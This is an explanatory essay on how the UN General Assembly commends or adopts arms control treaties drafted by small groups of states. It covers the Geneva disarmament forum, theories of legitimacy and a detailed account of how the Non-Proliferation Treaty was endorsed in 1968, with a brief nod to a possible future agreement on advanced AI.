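# General Assembly endorsement and the ratification of treaties drafted by a few states: the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons agreements and an agreement on advanced AI

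## How a weapons treaty is drafted, endorsed and ratified

In the multilateral treaties on weapons of mass destruction, states give up nuclear, biological or chemical weapons or accept limits on them. The four main ones are the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (1968), the Biological Weapons Convention (1972), the Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996). They are small-group treaties, meaning that far fewer states settled the text than it was meant to bind. Most of the drafting took place in a disarmament forum in Geneva whose members have never made up much more than a third of the world's states. The texts then went to the United Nations General Assembly (the Assembly), where each of the 193 member states has one vote. The Assembly commended the first three treaties and adopted the fourth, and the treaties then opened for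 signature by all states.

Endorsement here means a General Assembly resolution that commends, adopts or welcomes a treaty text. It does not oblige any state to join. Endorsement may have made treaties drafted by a few governments more legitimate in the eyes of the rest, and may have led more states to join sooner, but whether it had these effects is an open question. The same question arises for advanced AI, since any international agreement on it would probably begin as a draft by a few governments.

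### From mandate to membership

Most arms control treaties rest on years or decades of technical and legal work done before political conditions allow formal talks, according to Bennett's *Evolution of Treaties* (2025). The study, written for the Secure World Foundation, draws on 21 interviews with negotiators and other experts and on the records of ten treaties. At some point the General Assembly may pass a mandate, a resolution that asks for a treaty or sets principles for it, but governments can negotiate without one.

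Drafting comes next. Bennett found that small groups do most of it, even at large conferences, and that the chairperson often chooses their members and assembles the final text.

States settle a treaty's wording by adopting the text. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, which codifies the customary rules, they may do this by consensus or by a vote. At an international conference, the default requirement is two thirds of the states present and voting, according to the United Nations drafting manual *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003). Adoption does not yet bind any state to the treaty's substance, but a few clauses apply at once, including those on how states may join, because no state could join without them.

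A state signs a treaty to show that it intends to join. Signing does not impose the treaty's positive obligations, but the state must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The government then ratifies the treaty at home by seeking whatever approval its constitution requires, often from parliament, and passing the laws it will need to carry out the treaty. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) warns against confusing this domestic step with ratification in the international sense. A state commits itself to other states only when it deposits an instrument of ratification, a document normally signed by the head of state, head of government or foreign minister. It deposits the instrument with the depositary, the government or official that keeps the treaty. Ratification generally has no deadline, so a state may sign a treaty and leave it unratified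 for decades.

A treaty enters into force on the date it begins to bind its parties. The text sets the condition for this, commonly a fixed number of ratifications, but drafters can instead require that the states joining account for a given share of an activity such as trade. For example, the International Copper Study Group could start work definitively only when states with at least 80 percent of the trade in copper had accepted its terms. A state that never signed can usually join by accession, a single step with the same legal effect as ratification; "ratification" below covers both. Disarmament treaties often allow accession only once the treaty is in force.

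One modest practical effect of Assembly adoption is that the UN Secretary-General can become the treaty's depositary. The Secretary-General, who keeps more than 550 treaties, generally accepts a worldwide treaty only if the Assembly adopted it or a conference convened by a UN organ concluded it. Negotiators who work elsewhere usually deposit the text with the government that hosted them.

### The negotiating body in Geneva

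The forum that drafted most of these texts has had several names, and "the Geneva negotiating body" here refers to it under all its names since 1962. In 1960 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France set up its forerunner, a committee of ten states with five from each Cold War bloc. The committee achieved little and stopped meeting within months. In December 1961 the Assembly unanimously endorsed a US–Soviet agreement on a successor that added eight non-aligned members. The table tracks the body's membership and is based on Cartagena's *Mandate and Working Methods in the Conference on Disarmament* (2019) and the Acronym Institute's *Conference on Disarmament*.

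| Year | Name | Members | Who joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Ten-Nation Committee on Disarmament | 10 | Five Western and five Eastern-bloc states |
| 1962 | Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament | 18 | Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden, United Arab Republic |
| 1969 | Conference of the Committee on Disarmament | 26 | Argentina, Hungary, Japan, Mongolia, Morocco, Netherlands, Pakistan, Yugoslavia |
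| 1975 | Same | 31 | East and West Germany, Iran, Peru, Zaire |
| 1979–80 | Committee on Disarmament (Conference on Disarmament from 1984) | 40 | China and others; France took up a seat it had left empty |
| 1996 | Conference on Disarmament | About 60 | 23 states |
| 1999 | Same | 65 | Five states; Yugoslavia soon stopped taking part |

Two of the five recognised nuclear powers, France and China, were therefore absent while the body worked on the non-proliferation and biological weapons treaties.

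The UN houses, staffs and funds the Conference on Disarmament, and the UN Secretary-General appoints its secretary-general, but it is not an organ of the General Assembly. It adopts its own rules and agenda, taking the Assembly's recommendations into account, and reports to the Assembly at least once a year, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Conference on Disarmament*. Cartagena, a Spanish diplomat who served there, describes it as a body that the United Nations recognises but does not own. The 1962 committee had closer ties to the Assembly than its forerunner did, since it was based on an Assembly resolution and reported directly to the Assembly.

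By custom, the negotiating body in Geneva sends its finished treaties to the General Assembly for formal adoption before signature. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, describes this step as "taken for granted". No legal rule requires it, so negotiators could have skipped it.

The body works by consensus, so a text passes only if no participating state objects. Members take this to give each of them a veto, which they can use without giving reasons. The body still finished treaties, Cartagena argues, because for most of the Cold War it was multilateral mainly in form. The United States and the Soviet Union, its co-chairs until 1979, settled texts between themselves, their allies went along, and the wider membership changed details. In August 1975, for instance, the two delegations tabled identical drafts of a convention against the hostile use of environmental modification.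 The negotiators had finished by the following April, and the Assembly took up the text later that year. Cartagena may overstate the point for treaties on which the non-aligned members won real changes, which the individual histories cover. But the pattern explains why consensus worked then and failed later.

Members of the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva kept their vetoes after the Cold War blocs dissolved. The Conference has concluded no treaty since it negotiated the test ban of 1996, and that text reached the General Assembly only by bypassing the consensus rule. In a decision of June 2024, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the members recorded a "longstanding impasse on the commencement of negotiations on any agenda item". Non-members also need the members' consensus to take part as observers. The Conference received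 39 such requests for its 2024 session, invited 22 states and could not agree on the other requests. Most of the world's governments can therefore vote on a Geneva text only in the Assembly.

### Where the text comes from and what the Assembly does with it

Treaties drafted outside the General Assembly differ in how much the Assembly was involved. It is most involved when it convenes a negotiating conference that every member state may attend, as it did for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017. Such a text is hardly a small-group treaty, even if many of the nuclear-armed states' allies stay away. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was drafted in Geneva, but the Assembly had first passed a resolution setting principles for it, which gave states outside the negotiations some say in the treaty's purpose. The Assembly was less involved in the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The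 United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated it in separate talks, with little participation by the other members of the Eighteen-Nation Committee, although nuclear testing had been on the UN's agenda since 1954. A few governments could go further and write a treaty on a subject that the Assembly had never raised. Bennett expects the Assembly's part in arms control to grow, because governments increasingly use it to get around the deadlock in Geneva.

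The Assembly can act on a treaty in four ways, and writers on the subject often run them together.

A mandate comes before drafting. It can shape the treaty's contents, and it influences negotiators for years. Bennett's interviewees said that delegates repeatedly referred back to Assembly votes, especially at difficult points, as a benchmark for what the talks were supposed to produce.

When the General Assembly commends a treaty, it recommends to states a text that negotiators have already settled, without claiming to have drafted it. The Assembly commended the non-proliferation, biological and chemical weapons treaties.

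When the Assembly adopts a treaty, its own vote fixes the text. The United Nations notes in its drafting manual that the Assembly has done this many times with texts negotiated under bodies it had set up. A recent example outside the weapons field is the Accra Convention on Negotiable Cargo Documents, which the Assembly adopted by resolution 80/162 on 15 December 2025. The United Nations announced that the convention would open for signature in Ghana in the second half of 2026. The Assembly adopted the 1996 test ban treaty, rather than commending it, because negotiators in Geneva had failed to reach consensus on a text.

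The last kind of act is a resolution that welcomes a treaty already open for signature and urges states to join. The Assembly has passed such resolutions on the 1997 convention against anti-personnel mines, which governments had negotiated outside both the United Nations and the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. Such a resolution can hardly explain why states signed on the first day, but it could affect those that joined later.

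All four acts pass under the same voting rules. Article 18 of the UN Charter gives each member one vote. Most resolutions need a simple majority of the members present and voting, and decisions on important questions need two thirds, as a United Nations legal opinion sets out. The Charter's list of important questions includes recommendations on international peace and security. A state that abstains does not count as voting. If 100 states vote in favour, 40 against and 53 abstain, the resolution has 71 percent of the votes and passes under either rule, with the support of just over half the members. The endorsements of the four main treaties easily cleared both thresholds, so the choice of rule did not affect the outcome. The difference between the Assembly and Geneva did matter, because a single objector in Geneva can stop a text that the Assembly would pass by a large majority.

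### Legitimacy, uptake and compliance

Normative legitimacy is the right of a treaty or institution to be obeyed, judged by stated standards, such as whether the states it binds had a fair say in it. Perceived legitimacy is the belief of governments or publics that it has that right. An endorsement could provide one without the other. For example, a government may regard a treaty as legitimate because 150 states voted for it, while a critic objects that most of those states could not change its text.

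Uptake means how many states ratify, how fast they do so, and whether the states that matter most are among them. The last is especially important because a treaty can have well over a hundred parties and still lack the few holdouts whose weapons it was written to control. Compliance means what parties do after they join. A state may ratify promptly and cheat, or stay outside and observe the rules anyway, so evidence that a treaty works does not show that endorsement increased uptake.

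Legitimacy could plausibly lead more states to join a treaty. Bennett argues that where a treaty depends on a taboo against a weapon, the norm needs support from as many states as possible, including small ones. But Bennett also reports that states put security first when deciding whether to join an arms control treaty. Some interviewees, including current and former UN staff, said that Assembly votes only reflect what states already think. If they are right, a large majority for a treaty is a sign that many governments were ready to ratify, and the vote itself added little. Showing that states which voted yes also ratified early would not refute them, because existing approval of the treaty could explain both the vote and the early ratification.

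The greater obstacle to judging the effect of endorsement is that powerful states backed the endorsed treaties. Bennett concludes that sponsorship by large states is hugely important to the success of the vast majority of arms control treaties, and emphasizes that this includes treaties on weapons of mass destruction. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the non-proliferation and biological weapons treaties when they reached the Assembly, and both could use aid, alliances and security guarantees to encourage ratification. Many states may have joined because of the Assembly's approval, because of that encouragement, or because most states had no such weapons and gave up little by joining. The consensus rule adds a further distortion, since texts that a major power strongly opposed rarely got past the negotiations in Geneva, and so the Assembly seldom had the chance to endorse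 one.

Ideally one would compare treaties with equal backing and similar contents, some endorsed by the General Assembly and some not, but there are few arms control treaties to choose from. Bennett counted 35, including bilateral ones, for which wider membership is not at issue.

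## What law and theory say an Assembly endorsement can do

A General Assembly endorsement has almost no legal effect. If it leads more states to ratify a treaty, it must do so by changing either how governments see the treaty or what they lose by staying outside it. Lawyers and political scientists have proposed several ways this might happen, though some doubt that it does.

### Consent and recommendation

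Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state without its consent (Article 34). Article 11 lists the ways a state can consent to be bound, including signature, ratification and accession, and Articles 12 to 17 set conditions for them. States may also agree on other ways, so a treaty could in principle count a vote in the Assembly as consent. The four main weapons treaties all require ratification instead.

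A government can therefore vote for a treaty in the General Assembly and never sign it. Until it signs, it has no duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A signatory can end that duty by making clear that it will not join, as the United States did in 2002 with the statute of the International Criminal Court.

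Article 25 lets states apply a treaty, or part of it, before it enters into force if the treaty provides for this or the negotiating states agree to it. States applied the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally for nearly half a century. The Assembly can encourage provisional application but cannot impose it. A state can normally stop by telling the others that it does not intend to join the treaty.

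The Assembly can only make recommendations to members about their weapons. Article 10 of the United Nations Charter lets it discuss any matter within the Charter's scope and make recommendations to members. Article 11 applies this to the principles governing disarmament, and Article 13 to the development of international law. The Assembly can bind members on the organisation's internal affairs, such as their shares of the budget, but not on their arsenals, and it cannot make them negotiate. UNODA records that in 2018 the Assembly decided to convene a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Israel and the United States did not attend when the conference first met in 2019.

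The Assembly's involvement also does not guarantee quick ratification. The Assembly convened the conference that wrote the Vienna Convention through two resolutions, in 1966 and 1967. Delegates adopted the text in May 1969, but it did not enter into force until January 1980.

### Resolutions as evidence of custom

Customary international law can also bind states that never joined a treaty. Custom forms when states generally follow a practice and believe that the law requires it, a belief that lawyers call *opinio juris*. Assembly resolutions can help show that this belief exists. The International Court of Justice (1996) considered how far they do so when the Assembly asked it whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons.

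Some governments relied on a long series of resolutions, beginning in 1961, in which the Assembly had called the use of nuclear weapons illegal. Others replied that the resolutions were not binding and that many states, including nuclear powers, had not supported them. The first group answered that the resolutions only stated existing law, so votes against them could not undo that law.

The Court held that resolutions "may sometimes have normative value" even though they do not bind. Whether a particular resolution has such value depends on its content, the conditions in which the Assembly adopted it, and whether states regard its contents as law. A series of resolutions can also show a legal belief forming gradually. The nuclear resolutions did not establish such a belief because several had drawn substantial numbers of negative votes and abstentions. The Court also noted that in 1961 the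 Assembly had applied general rules of war to nuclear weapons, which would have been unnecessary if a specific prohibition already existed. The Assembly's yearly requests for a convention showed that a very large part of the world wanted a ban, but the continuing practice of deterrence prevented a customary ban from forming.

When the Assembly commends a treaty and hopes that states will join it, it treats the treaty's duties as ones they have yet to accept. By this reasoning, the resolution is weak evidence that those duties already bind every state. Wide membership is better evidence. The International Court of Justice mentioned the broad accession to the Hague and Geneva conventions on the conduct of war when it described their fundamental rules as binding on all states, whether or not they had ratified. In its 1969 judgment on the North Sea continental shelf, the Court had also looked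 for participation by the states whose interests a rule specially affects.

Custom is least likely to bind the states that a weapons treaty most needs, because those states are often the holdouts. The International Court of Justice suggested as much in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, when it observed that states had so far outlawed weapons of mass destruction through specific instruments, most recently the biological and chemical weapons conventions.

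### The Security Council's power to bind

Unlike the General Assembly, the Security Council can make decisions that all UN members have agreed, under the Charter, to carry out. It has fifteen members, five of which are permanent and hold a veto. The Council used this power in resolution 1540, adopted unanimously on 28 April 2004, to keep nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from terrorists and smugglers. The existing treaties dealt mainly with governments' own weapons programmes.

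Resolution 1540 forbids states from helping non-state actors acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also pass and enforce laws against attempts by non-state actors to do so, and must control related materials, including at their borders and in exports. These duties applied without ratification by any parliament, even to states that had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Council specified, however, that the resolution did not alter any state's rights or obligations under the main weapons treaties.

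Several governments accepted the aim but objected to the method. The Council usually acts on a particular crisis, such as by imposing sanctions on one country. Here it set general rules with no end date, much as a treaty would, and most of the states bound by them had no vote. In the debate before the vote, India complained that the Council was assuming the power to legislate for the world and could upset the balance between itself and the Assembly. Supporters replied that the danger was urgent and a treaty would take years. They could also have argued that every member had accepted the Council's authority on joining the United Nations.

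States have treated the Council's resolution as binding, which in practice settled the legal argument in the Council's favor. But the resolution largely requires governments to pass laws and run inspections at home, and a reluctant government can do both badly. Governments still needed to accept the rules even though the resolution was binding, and the Assembly might supply that acceptance.

### Approval and right process

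The best-known account of how the United Nations confers legitimacy is the political scientist Inis Claude's *Collective Legitimization as a Political Function of the United Nations* (1966). It describes the organisation as a "dispenser of politically significant approval and disapproval" of what states claim and do. Governments seek majorities there because approval is useful to them, even though it does not oblige anyone to act.

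One use of endorsement is to save a government's other diplomatic resources. Brewer (1972) argued in *Collective Legitimization in International Organizations Concept and Practice* that a government can do this when it wins support because others think it is in the right. A treaty's sponsors would then need less aid and fewer favours and threats to obtain each ratification.

Brewer thought Claude's concept too loose because it mixed political, legal and moral approval without saying how they were related. He limited legitimacy to what people regard as morally right. The difference matters when powerful states sponsor a treaty and use pressure to win a majority for it. The vote might still count as political approval, but it would do little to persuade anyone who knew how they had won it.

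According to Brewer, an organisation is better able to legitimize when it has more members, because people take a large vote to reflect a wide moral consensus, and when influence is spread among those members. He rated the Organization of American States and the Warsaw Treaty Organization low because one country appeared to dominate each. By this standard the Assembly should rank above the Geneva negotiating body, at least for the period when the superpowers ran that body. The effect of size is hard to test on the four main treaties because all four reached the Assembly after the UN's membership had begun to grow rapidly in 1955.

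Brewer's other observation is easier to test. The same organization carries more weight with some governments than with others, and this changes over time. He cited the political scientist Ernst Haas's finding that Egypt and India at first saw the Charter as a conspiracy to preserve the status quo, and later came to expect the United Nations to act against colonialism. An endorsement in 1968 could therefore have carried much weight with India on one subject and little on another. An organization can also lose its influence. Brewer saw evidence that the UN's support for the American intervention in Korea had reduced the legitimacy of its role in collective security. If the Assembly often approved texts that outsiders considered unfair, its approval might likewise lose value.

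The lawyer Thomas Franck put more weight on procedure. In *Legitimacy in the International System* (Franck, 1988), he asked why states so often obey rules backed by so little coercion. Thomas (2013) dates the rapid growth of writing on legitimacy in international law from a book Franck published in 1990.

Franck, in *Fairness in International Law and Institutions*, defined legitimacy as the quality that leads people to believe a rule is fair because its makers followed "right process". He measured it by four properties of the rule:

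- **Determinacy** is how clearly the text tells states what to do. A 1958 convention let the continental shelf extend as far as anyone could exploit the seabed, which settled very little. The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention gave distances and depths.
- **Symbolic validation** comes from cues, such as ritual and pedigree, that mark a rule as part of the established order.
- **Coherence** means that the rule treats like cases alike and justifies its distinctions by general principles.
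- **Adherence** means that the rule fits the community's accepted rules about how to make rules.

Assembly endorsement would fall mainly under pedigree and adherence. Franck's examples of symbols include the UN flag, peacekeepers' helmets and ambassadors' credentials, so extending the idea to treaties is an inference. A limit he describes in peacekeeping probably applies to treaties too. Lightly armed soldiers in blue helmets can hold a truce line because both sides want the truce, but they lose that authority when the fighters have not decided to stop. An Assembly vote might similarly help a government that is inclined to join but have no effect on a determined holdout.

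A good pedigree also cannot fix defects in a treaty's text. A treaty that lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else may have an excellent pedigree and still look incoherent to the states it restricts. Franck wrote that lawyers have historically thought state consent necessary, though not always sufficient, for a rule to be legitimate. He added that a community's basic rules apply to a state whether or not it has specifically agreed to them.

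His theory mainly concerns obedience to existing rules, but he also wrote that legitimacy and justice pull states towards agreement with a proposed text. This pull is hard to measure. Inferring a treaty's legitimacy from the number of states that joined it assumes that legitimacy led them to join. A fair test would record how negotiators wrote and adopted the text before looking at which states ratified it.

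### A say in the text

Some writers set standards that a final vote could only partly meet. Bodansky (1999), in *The Legitimacy of International Governance*, distinguished general consent to an institution from specific consent to each of its decisions. Both sides in the dispute over resolution 1540 could appeal to consent because members had consented to the Council but not to the new rules.

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, argued that the consent of states is not enough to make such an institution legitimate, because many governments do not represent their people and a weak state may have no acceptable alternative to consenting. They asked instead for the continuing consent of democratic states, minimal moral standards, benefits that feasible alternatives would not provide, and enough openness for outsiders to check and contest what the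 institution does. A lopsided Assembly vote meets little of this by itself, since it counts autocracies and democracies equally and does not show whether the states in the majority had a real choice.

*The Club Model of Multilateral Cooperation and Problems of Democratic Legitimacy* (Keohane and Nye, 2001) explains why small groups draft so much of the world's regulation. After the Second World War, ministers from a few mostly rich countries negotiated trade or monetary rules among themselves and presented the results to everyone else. They could reach agreement because they were few, worked on one subject at a time and kept outsiders at a distance. The same features made the arrangement hard to defend once developing countries and campaign groups demanded to take part.

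The Geneva negotiating body included more states than these clubs, but for years two governments settled its main texts. Sending the result to the Assembly gave the other states a vote without reopening the bargain, so the drafters risked little. The other states might value the vote less for the same reason. On this account, its value to them should depend on whether they could have changed the text, either in Geneva or by threatening to withhold their votes.

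### Approval as information

According to another group of theories, governments and publics often cannot judge a distant proposal themselves, so they look at who else approves of it. An Assembly endorsement could therefore influence them even if they don't believe the Assembly has moral standing.

These theories come from research on the Security Council and the use of force. *Coercion Through IOs* (Thompson 2006) argues that a powerful state that goes through the Council reassures others that its aims are limited, because members with different interests have examined and accepted them. *Securing Approval* (Chapman 2011) emphasizes that publics learn more when approval comes from a body whose members often disagree with the government seeking it. *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize the Use of Force* (Voeten 2005) traces the Council's influence to a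 bargain among governments that restrains the superpower, and finds fair procedure a poor explanation.

The argument would apply to a small foreign ministry that has no weapons experts and receives a long treaty written by two superpowers. The ministry cannot tell whether the inspections would be a burden or whether the promised benefits are real. It has some reason to think the treaty is acceptable if governments that had criticized the draft vote yes, but it learns little from the votes of the sponsors' allies, who would probably have voted yes anyway.

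The signal is weaker in the Assembly than in the Council, however. A Council member that approves a war may have to help pay for it or answer for its consequences, and a permanent member gives up the chance to block it. A government that votes for a treaty in the Assembly gives up almost nothing and remains free not to join. Most experiments on this mechanism also concern public opinion about military force rather than decisions to ratify.

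### Power and self-interest

Sceptics think all these accounts exaggerate the role of institutions. Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, argued that institutions largely reflect the distribution of power and have little independent effect on what states do. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?*, argued that states often comply with a treaty because it asks for little more than they would have done without it.

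If this is right, states voted for the weapons treaties for the same reasons they joined them, and the Assembly votes only recorded what governments had already decided, as some of Bennett's interviewees believed.

This view explains a good deal, but it does not easily explain why sponsors put so much effort into the vote. If endorsement is only ceremony, the United States and the Soviet Union had no reason to concede anything for a larger majority. A sceptic can answer that delegations like to avoid embarrassment and lose little by making small concessions. That answer is less convincing for larger concessions, and one place to look for those is the negotiations before the 1968 vote on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

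### What each account predicts

Few of these works cover the ratification of arms control treaties, so the predictions in the table extend their arguments to it. Each prediction compares states that are otherwise similar.

| Account | Expected if it is right | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Collective approval (Claude, Brewer) | Governments that respect the Assembly join endorsed treaties sooner than similar unendorsed ones | They join both equally fast |
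| Right process (Franck) | Governments that like a treaty's terms still hesitate if its sponsors broke the usual procedure | Irregular procedure causes no delay among them |
| A say in the text (Bodansky, Buchanan and Keohane, Keohane and Nye) | States that took part in drafting join sooner than those that did not | Taking part makes no difference once the terms are equally good for both |
| Information (Thompson, Chapman, Voeten) | Ratifications rise after known critics vote yes, mainly among states with little expertise | They rise just as much after a predictable vote |
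| Power and self-interest (Mearsheimer, Downs and colleagues) | Threats, alliances and aid predict who joins, and endorsement adds nothing | Endorsement still matters among states with the same threats and ties |

Much of the evidence that people cite for endorsement is consistent with all five accounts in the table. Under each account, states that vote yes should ratify sooner than those that abstain or vote no. Each also allows for nearly universal membership with a few armed holdouts, since even someone who thinks legitimacy matters would expect some governments to put their own weapons first. Counting parties or matching votes to ratifications therefore cannot show which account is right.

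The same problem affects states that abstained and joined years later. They may have come to accept the rule as more states joined, or a rival may have disarmed, or an ally may have made membership a condition of help. Timing can help separate these explanations. An abstainer that joins soon after receiving a security guarantee supports the sceptics more than one that joins when its security hasn't changed. Its officials' private statements from the time would be better evidence than the speech they gave on joining.

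States that won changes to a text should join sooner both because they had a say and because the treaty now suits them better. One way to separate these effects is to compare them with states that benefited from the same change without having asked for it. Suppose a clause on peaceful nuclear technology helps ten countries, three of which negotiated it. If only those three ratify early, having a say probably mattered, but if all ten do, the benefit of the clause is the simpler explanation.

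States that became independent after an Assembly vote offer another comparison. They did not take part in the vote, so the result cannot have recorded their opinion. If they joined endorsed treaties faster than unendorsed ones with similar terms and backing, it would be hard to attribute the whole difference to attitudes that existed before the vote. But new states also tend to join treaties that most others have joined, and some take over the treaties of the state they left, so a researcher would have to separate the effect of endorsement from these other influences.

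## The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union changed parts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 to win votes in the General Assembly. Non-nuclear states had already won larger changes in Geneva, where they could appeal to principles the Assembly had laid down in 1965. There is therefore good reason to think that the Assembly shaped the treaty, but less reason to think that its vote led states to join.

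### The mandates of 1961 and 1965

Ireland had been raising the spread of nuclear weapons in the Assembly since 1958. On 4 December 1961 the Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish text as resolution 1665 (XVI), which called for an international agreement. Under it, nuclear powers would keep control of their weapons and would not give other states the information needed to make them. The other states would not make or acquire nuclear weapons. The resolution did not call for the nuclear powers to give up weapons they already had. These undertakings, with changes, became Articles I and II of the treaty.

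Serious talks took another four years to begin. According to *The Question of the Non-proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968), a French Foreign Ministry memorandum for French embassies, the Cuban missile crisis and the test-ban talks pushed the subject aside until two developments revived it. The United States proposed a multilateral nuclear force with its NATO allies, and China exploded its first nuclear device in October 1964. The Soviet Union wanted a treaty that would deprive West Germany of any hope of nuclear weapons, while China's test confirmed American fears about their spread.

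The eight non-aligned members of the Eighteen-Nation Committee in Geneva then proposed terms. On 19 November 1965 the Assembly adopted them as resolution 2028 (XX), by 93 votes to none with five abstentions. It set five principles for the treaty:

- It should have no loopholes through which any state could spread nuclear weapons, directly or indirectly.
- It should strike an acceptable balance between the obligations of nuclear and non-nuclear powers.
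- It should be a step towards general disarmament and especially nuclear disarmament.
- It should contain workable provisions to make it effective.
- It should leave groups of states free to set up regional zones without nuclear weapons.

Both superpowers voted for the resolution, so they could hardly argue later that their own arsenals were irrelevant to the treaty. Delegates used the principle of balance even though it was vague. *Disarmament and Related Matters*, a chapter on 1967 in the United Nations yearbook, lists the "balance of mutual obligations" among the main subjects of that year's talks in Geneva.

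### What changed in Geneva

On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted separate but identical drafts to the Eighteen-Nation Committee. Each draft had a preamble and eight articles. Under their terms, nuclear powers would not transfer nuclear weapons or help others make them, and non-nuclear states would not receive or make them. Article III, on inspection, was blank because the two governments had not agreed on it. The promises on disarmament and on sharing the benefits of nuclear technology were mostly in the preamble, where they imposed no duty to act.

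All committee members welcomed the drafts, but only Canada, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and Poland supported them without reservation. Mexico wanted the preamble's promises moved into the articles. Sweden wanted inspections to cover the nuclear powers' civilian plants too, at least gradually. Romania and the United Arab Republic, as Egypt was then called, asked for security guarantees. Brazil, supported by India, wanted the right to develop nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes such as excavation. India also insisted that the nuclear powers stop making nuclear weapons.

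Mexico got most of what it wanted. The draft that reached the Assembly had articles on peaceful nuclear energy, the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions and regional zones free of nuclear weapons. Article VI committed each party to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. Sweden secured further review conferences and an explicit reference to nuclear disarmament in Article VI. The sponsors also dropped the unlimited duration in their August draft, to which Italy had objected. The treaty would instead run for 25 years, after which the parties would decide how long to extend it.

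The sponsors refused demands that would have changed their own military position. They would not stop making nuclear weapons, and they rejected any non-nuclear state's right to build nuclear explosives. They also refused to accept compulsory inspection themselves. American officials told Romania that the Soviet Union would not conclude a treaty on those terms, according to an internal history released by the U.S. State Department (2018). The United States offered to let inspectors into its civilian plants.

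Disagreement over inspection also kept the Committee from finishing in 1967. Euratom, the nuclear organisation of the European Community, already had its own inspectors in West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Those governments wanted the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to verify Euratom's work instead of repeating it. The Soviet Union would not accept any mention of other inspection systems in the text. The compromise let states make agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other states", which both sides understood to include Euratom. This compromise came too late for the Committee, which adjourned on 14 December with only an interim report. The sponsors submitted a complete draft in January and a revised one on 11 March 1968.

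France, whose seat on the Committee was still empty, told the Assembly in 1967 that it would abstain on every item connected with the Committee's work.

On 19 December 1967 the Assembly voted 112 to 1, with 4 abstentions, to ask for a full report by 15 March and to prepare for a resumed session. It also called a conference of non-nuclear states for August 1968. The sponsors wanted governments to sign the treaty before the conference could make demands that the sponsors would have to refuse.

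### The resumed session of 1968

Both superpowers lobbied for votes before the Assembly met again on 24 April. The United States sent an appeal to other members on 23 March. *Memo to Soviet Ambassadors to Notify Heads of State* (Wilson Center, 1968) shows that Moscow told its ambassadors to explain the Soviet position to heads of state and foreign ministers. An American analysis in April found only 22 of the 124 members in favour and another 26 probably in favour. Most Latin American and African governments would not commit themselves.

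The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (2025) described what followed in a once-classified history of its work under President Johnson. On 1 May the sponsors introduced a draft resolution endorsing the treaty. No Latin American country co-sponsored it, and only two black African states did. Mexico then circulated a paper to other Latin American delegations proposing amendments to the treaty itself. American officials feared that discussing any amendment would "open (the) floodgates", and one pressed the point so hard that Chile's delegate accused him of making "arguments of authority". Mexico agreed not to submit its amendments formally but would not withdraw them.

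On 13 May the American and Soviet delegations counted only 60 to 80 members who would support their resolution as it stood. Two days later they decided to work out "cosmetic changes" to the resolution and the treaty that would win wider support without affecting the substance. They agreed on the treaty changes on 23 May and presented them to the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, on 31 May.

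| Part of the treaty | What changed | Who had asked |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble, on the arms race | Parties also declare an intention to take effective measures towards nuclear disarmament | Yugoslavia |
| Preamble, new final paragraph | Recalls the UN Charter's rule against the threat or use of force, and its aim of spending as little as possible on arms | Mexico |
| Article IV, on peaceful nuclear energy | Parties undertake to facilitate exchanges, which now include equipment and materials, with regard for developing areas | Mexico sought changes to the article; Italy had pressed for assured supplies |
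| Article V, on peaceful nuclear explosions | Non-nuclear parties are to obtain the benefits through an international body, and talks on this are to begin soon after entry into force | Mexico, with an addition from Yugoslavia |

Article VI did not change. The United States refused a Soviet suggestion to add Romania's proposed duty to negotiate a complete ban on nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union refused an American suggestion to name limits on strategic missiles. The treaty's main disarmament commitment therefore came from the talks in Geneva.

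The sponsors also revised their resolution so that the Assembly "commends" the treaty instead of "endorses" it. In the record of the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1576th Meeting* (1968), Finland's delegate explained on the sponsors' behalf that this matched the wording of the Assembly's resolution on the Outer Space Treaty. The milder verb also suited governments that found the text acceptable but poor. Sudan co-sponsored the resolution even though it would have preferred a treaty that limited the production of nuclear weapons and ruled out their use against non-nuclear countries. Its delegate warned that if the Assembly delayed, it might end up with nothing.

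Finland's delegate also called the resolution "an integral part of the legislative process" by which the treaty would take effect. That overstated its legal role, but the resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968), did ask the depositaries to open the treaty for signature as early as possible and the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament talks urgently. It also expressed the hope that both nuclear and non-nuclear states would join, and the conviction that signatories would be able to obtain nuclear materials for peaceful use, which Italy had wanted the treaty to promise more firmly.

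The revised resolution gained 20 more sponsors, including Italy and 13 Latin American countries. On 12 June the Assembly adopted it as resolution 2373 (XXII), by 95 votes to 4 with 21 abstentions.

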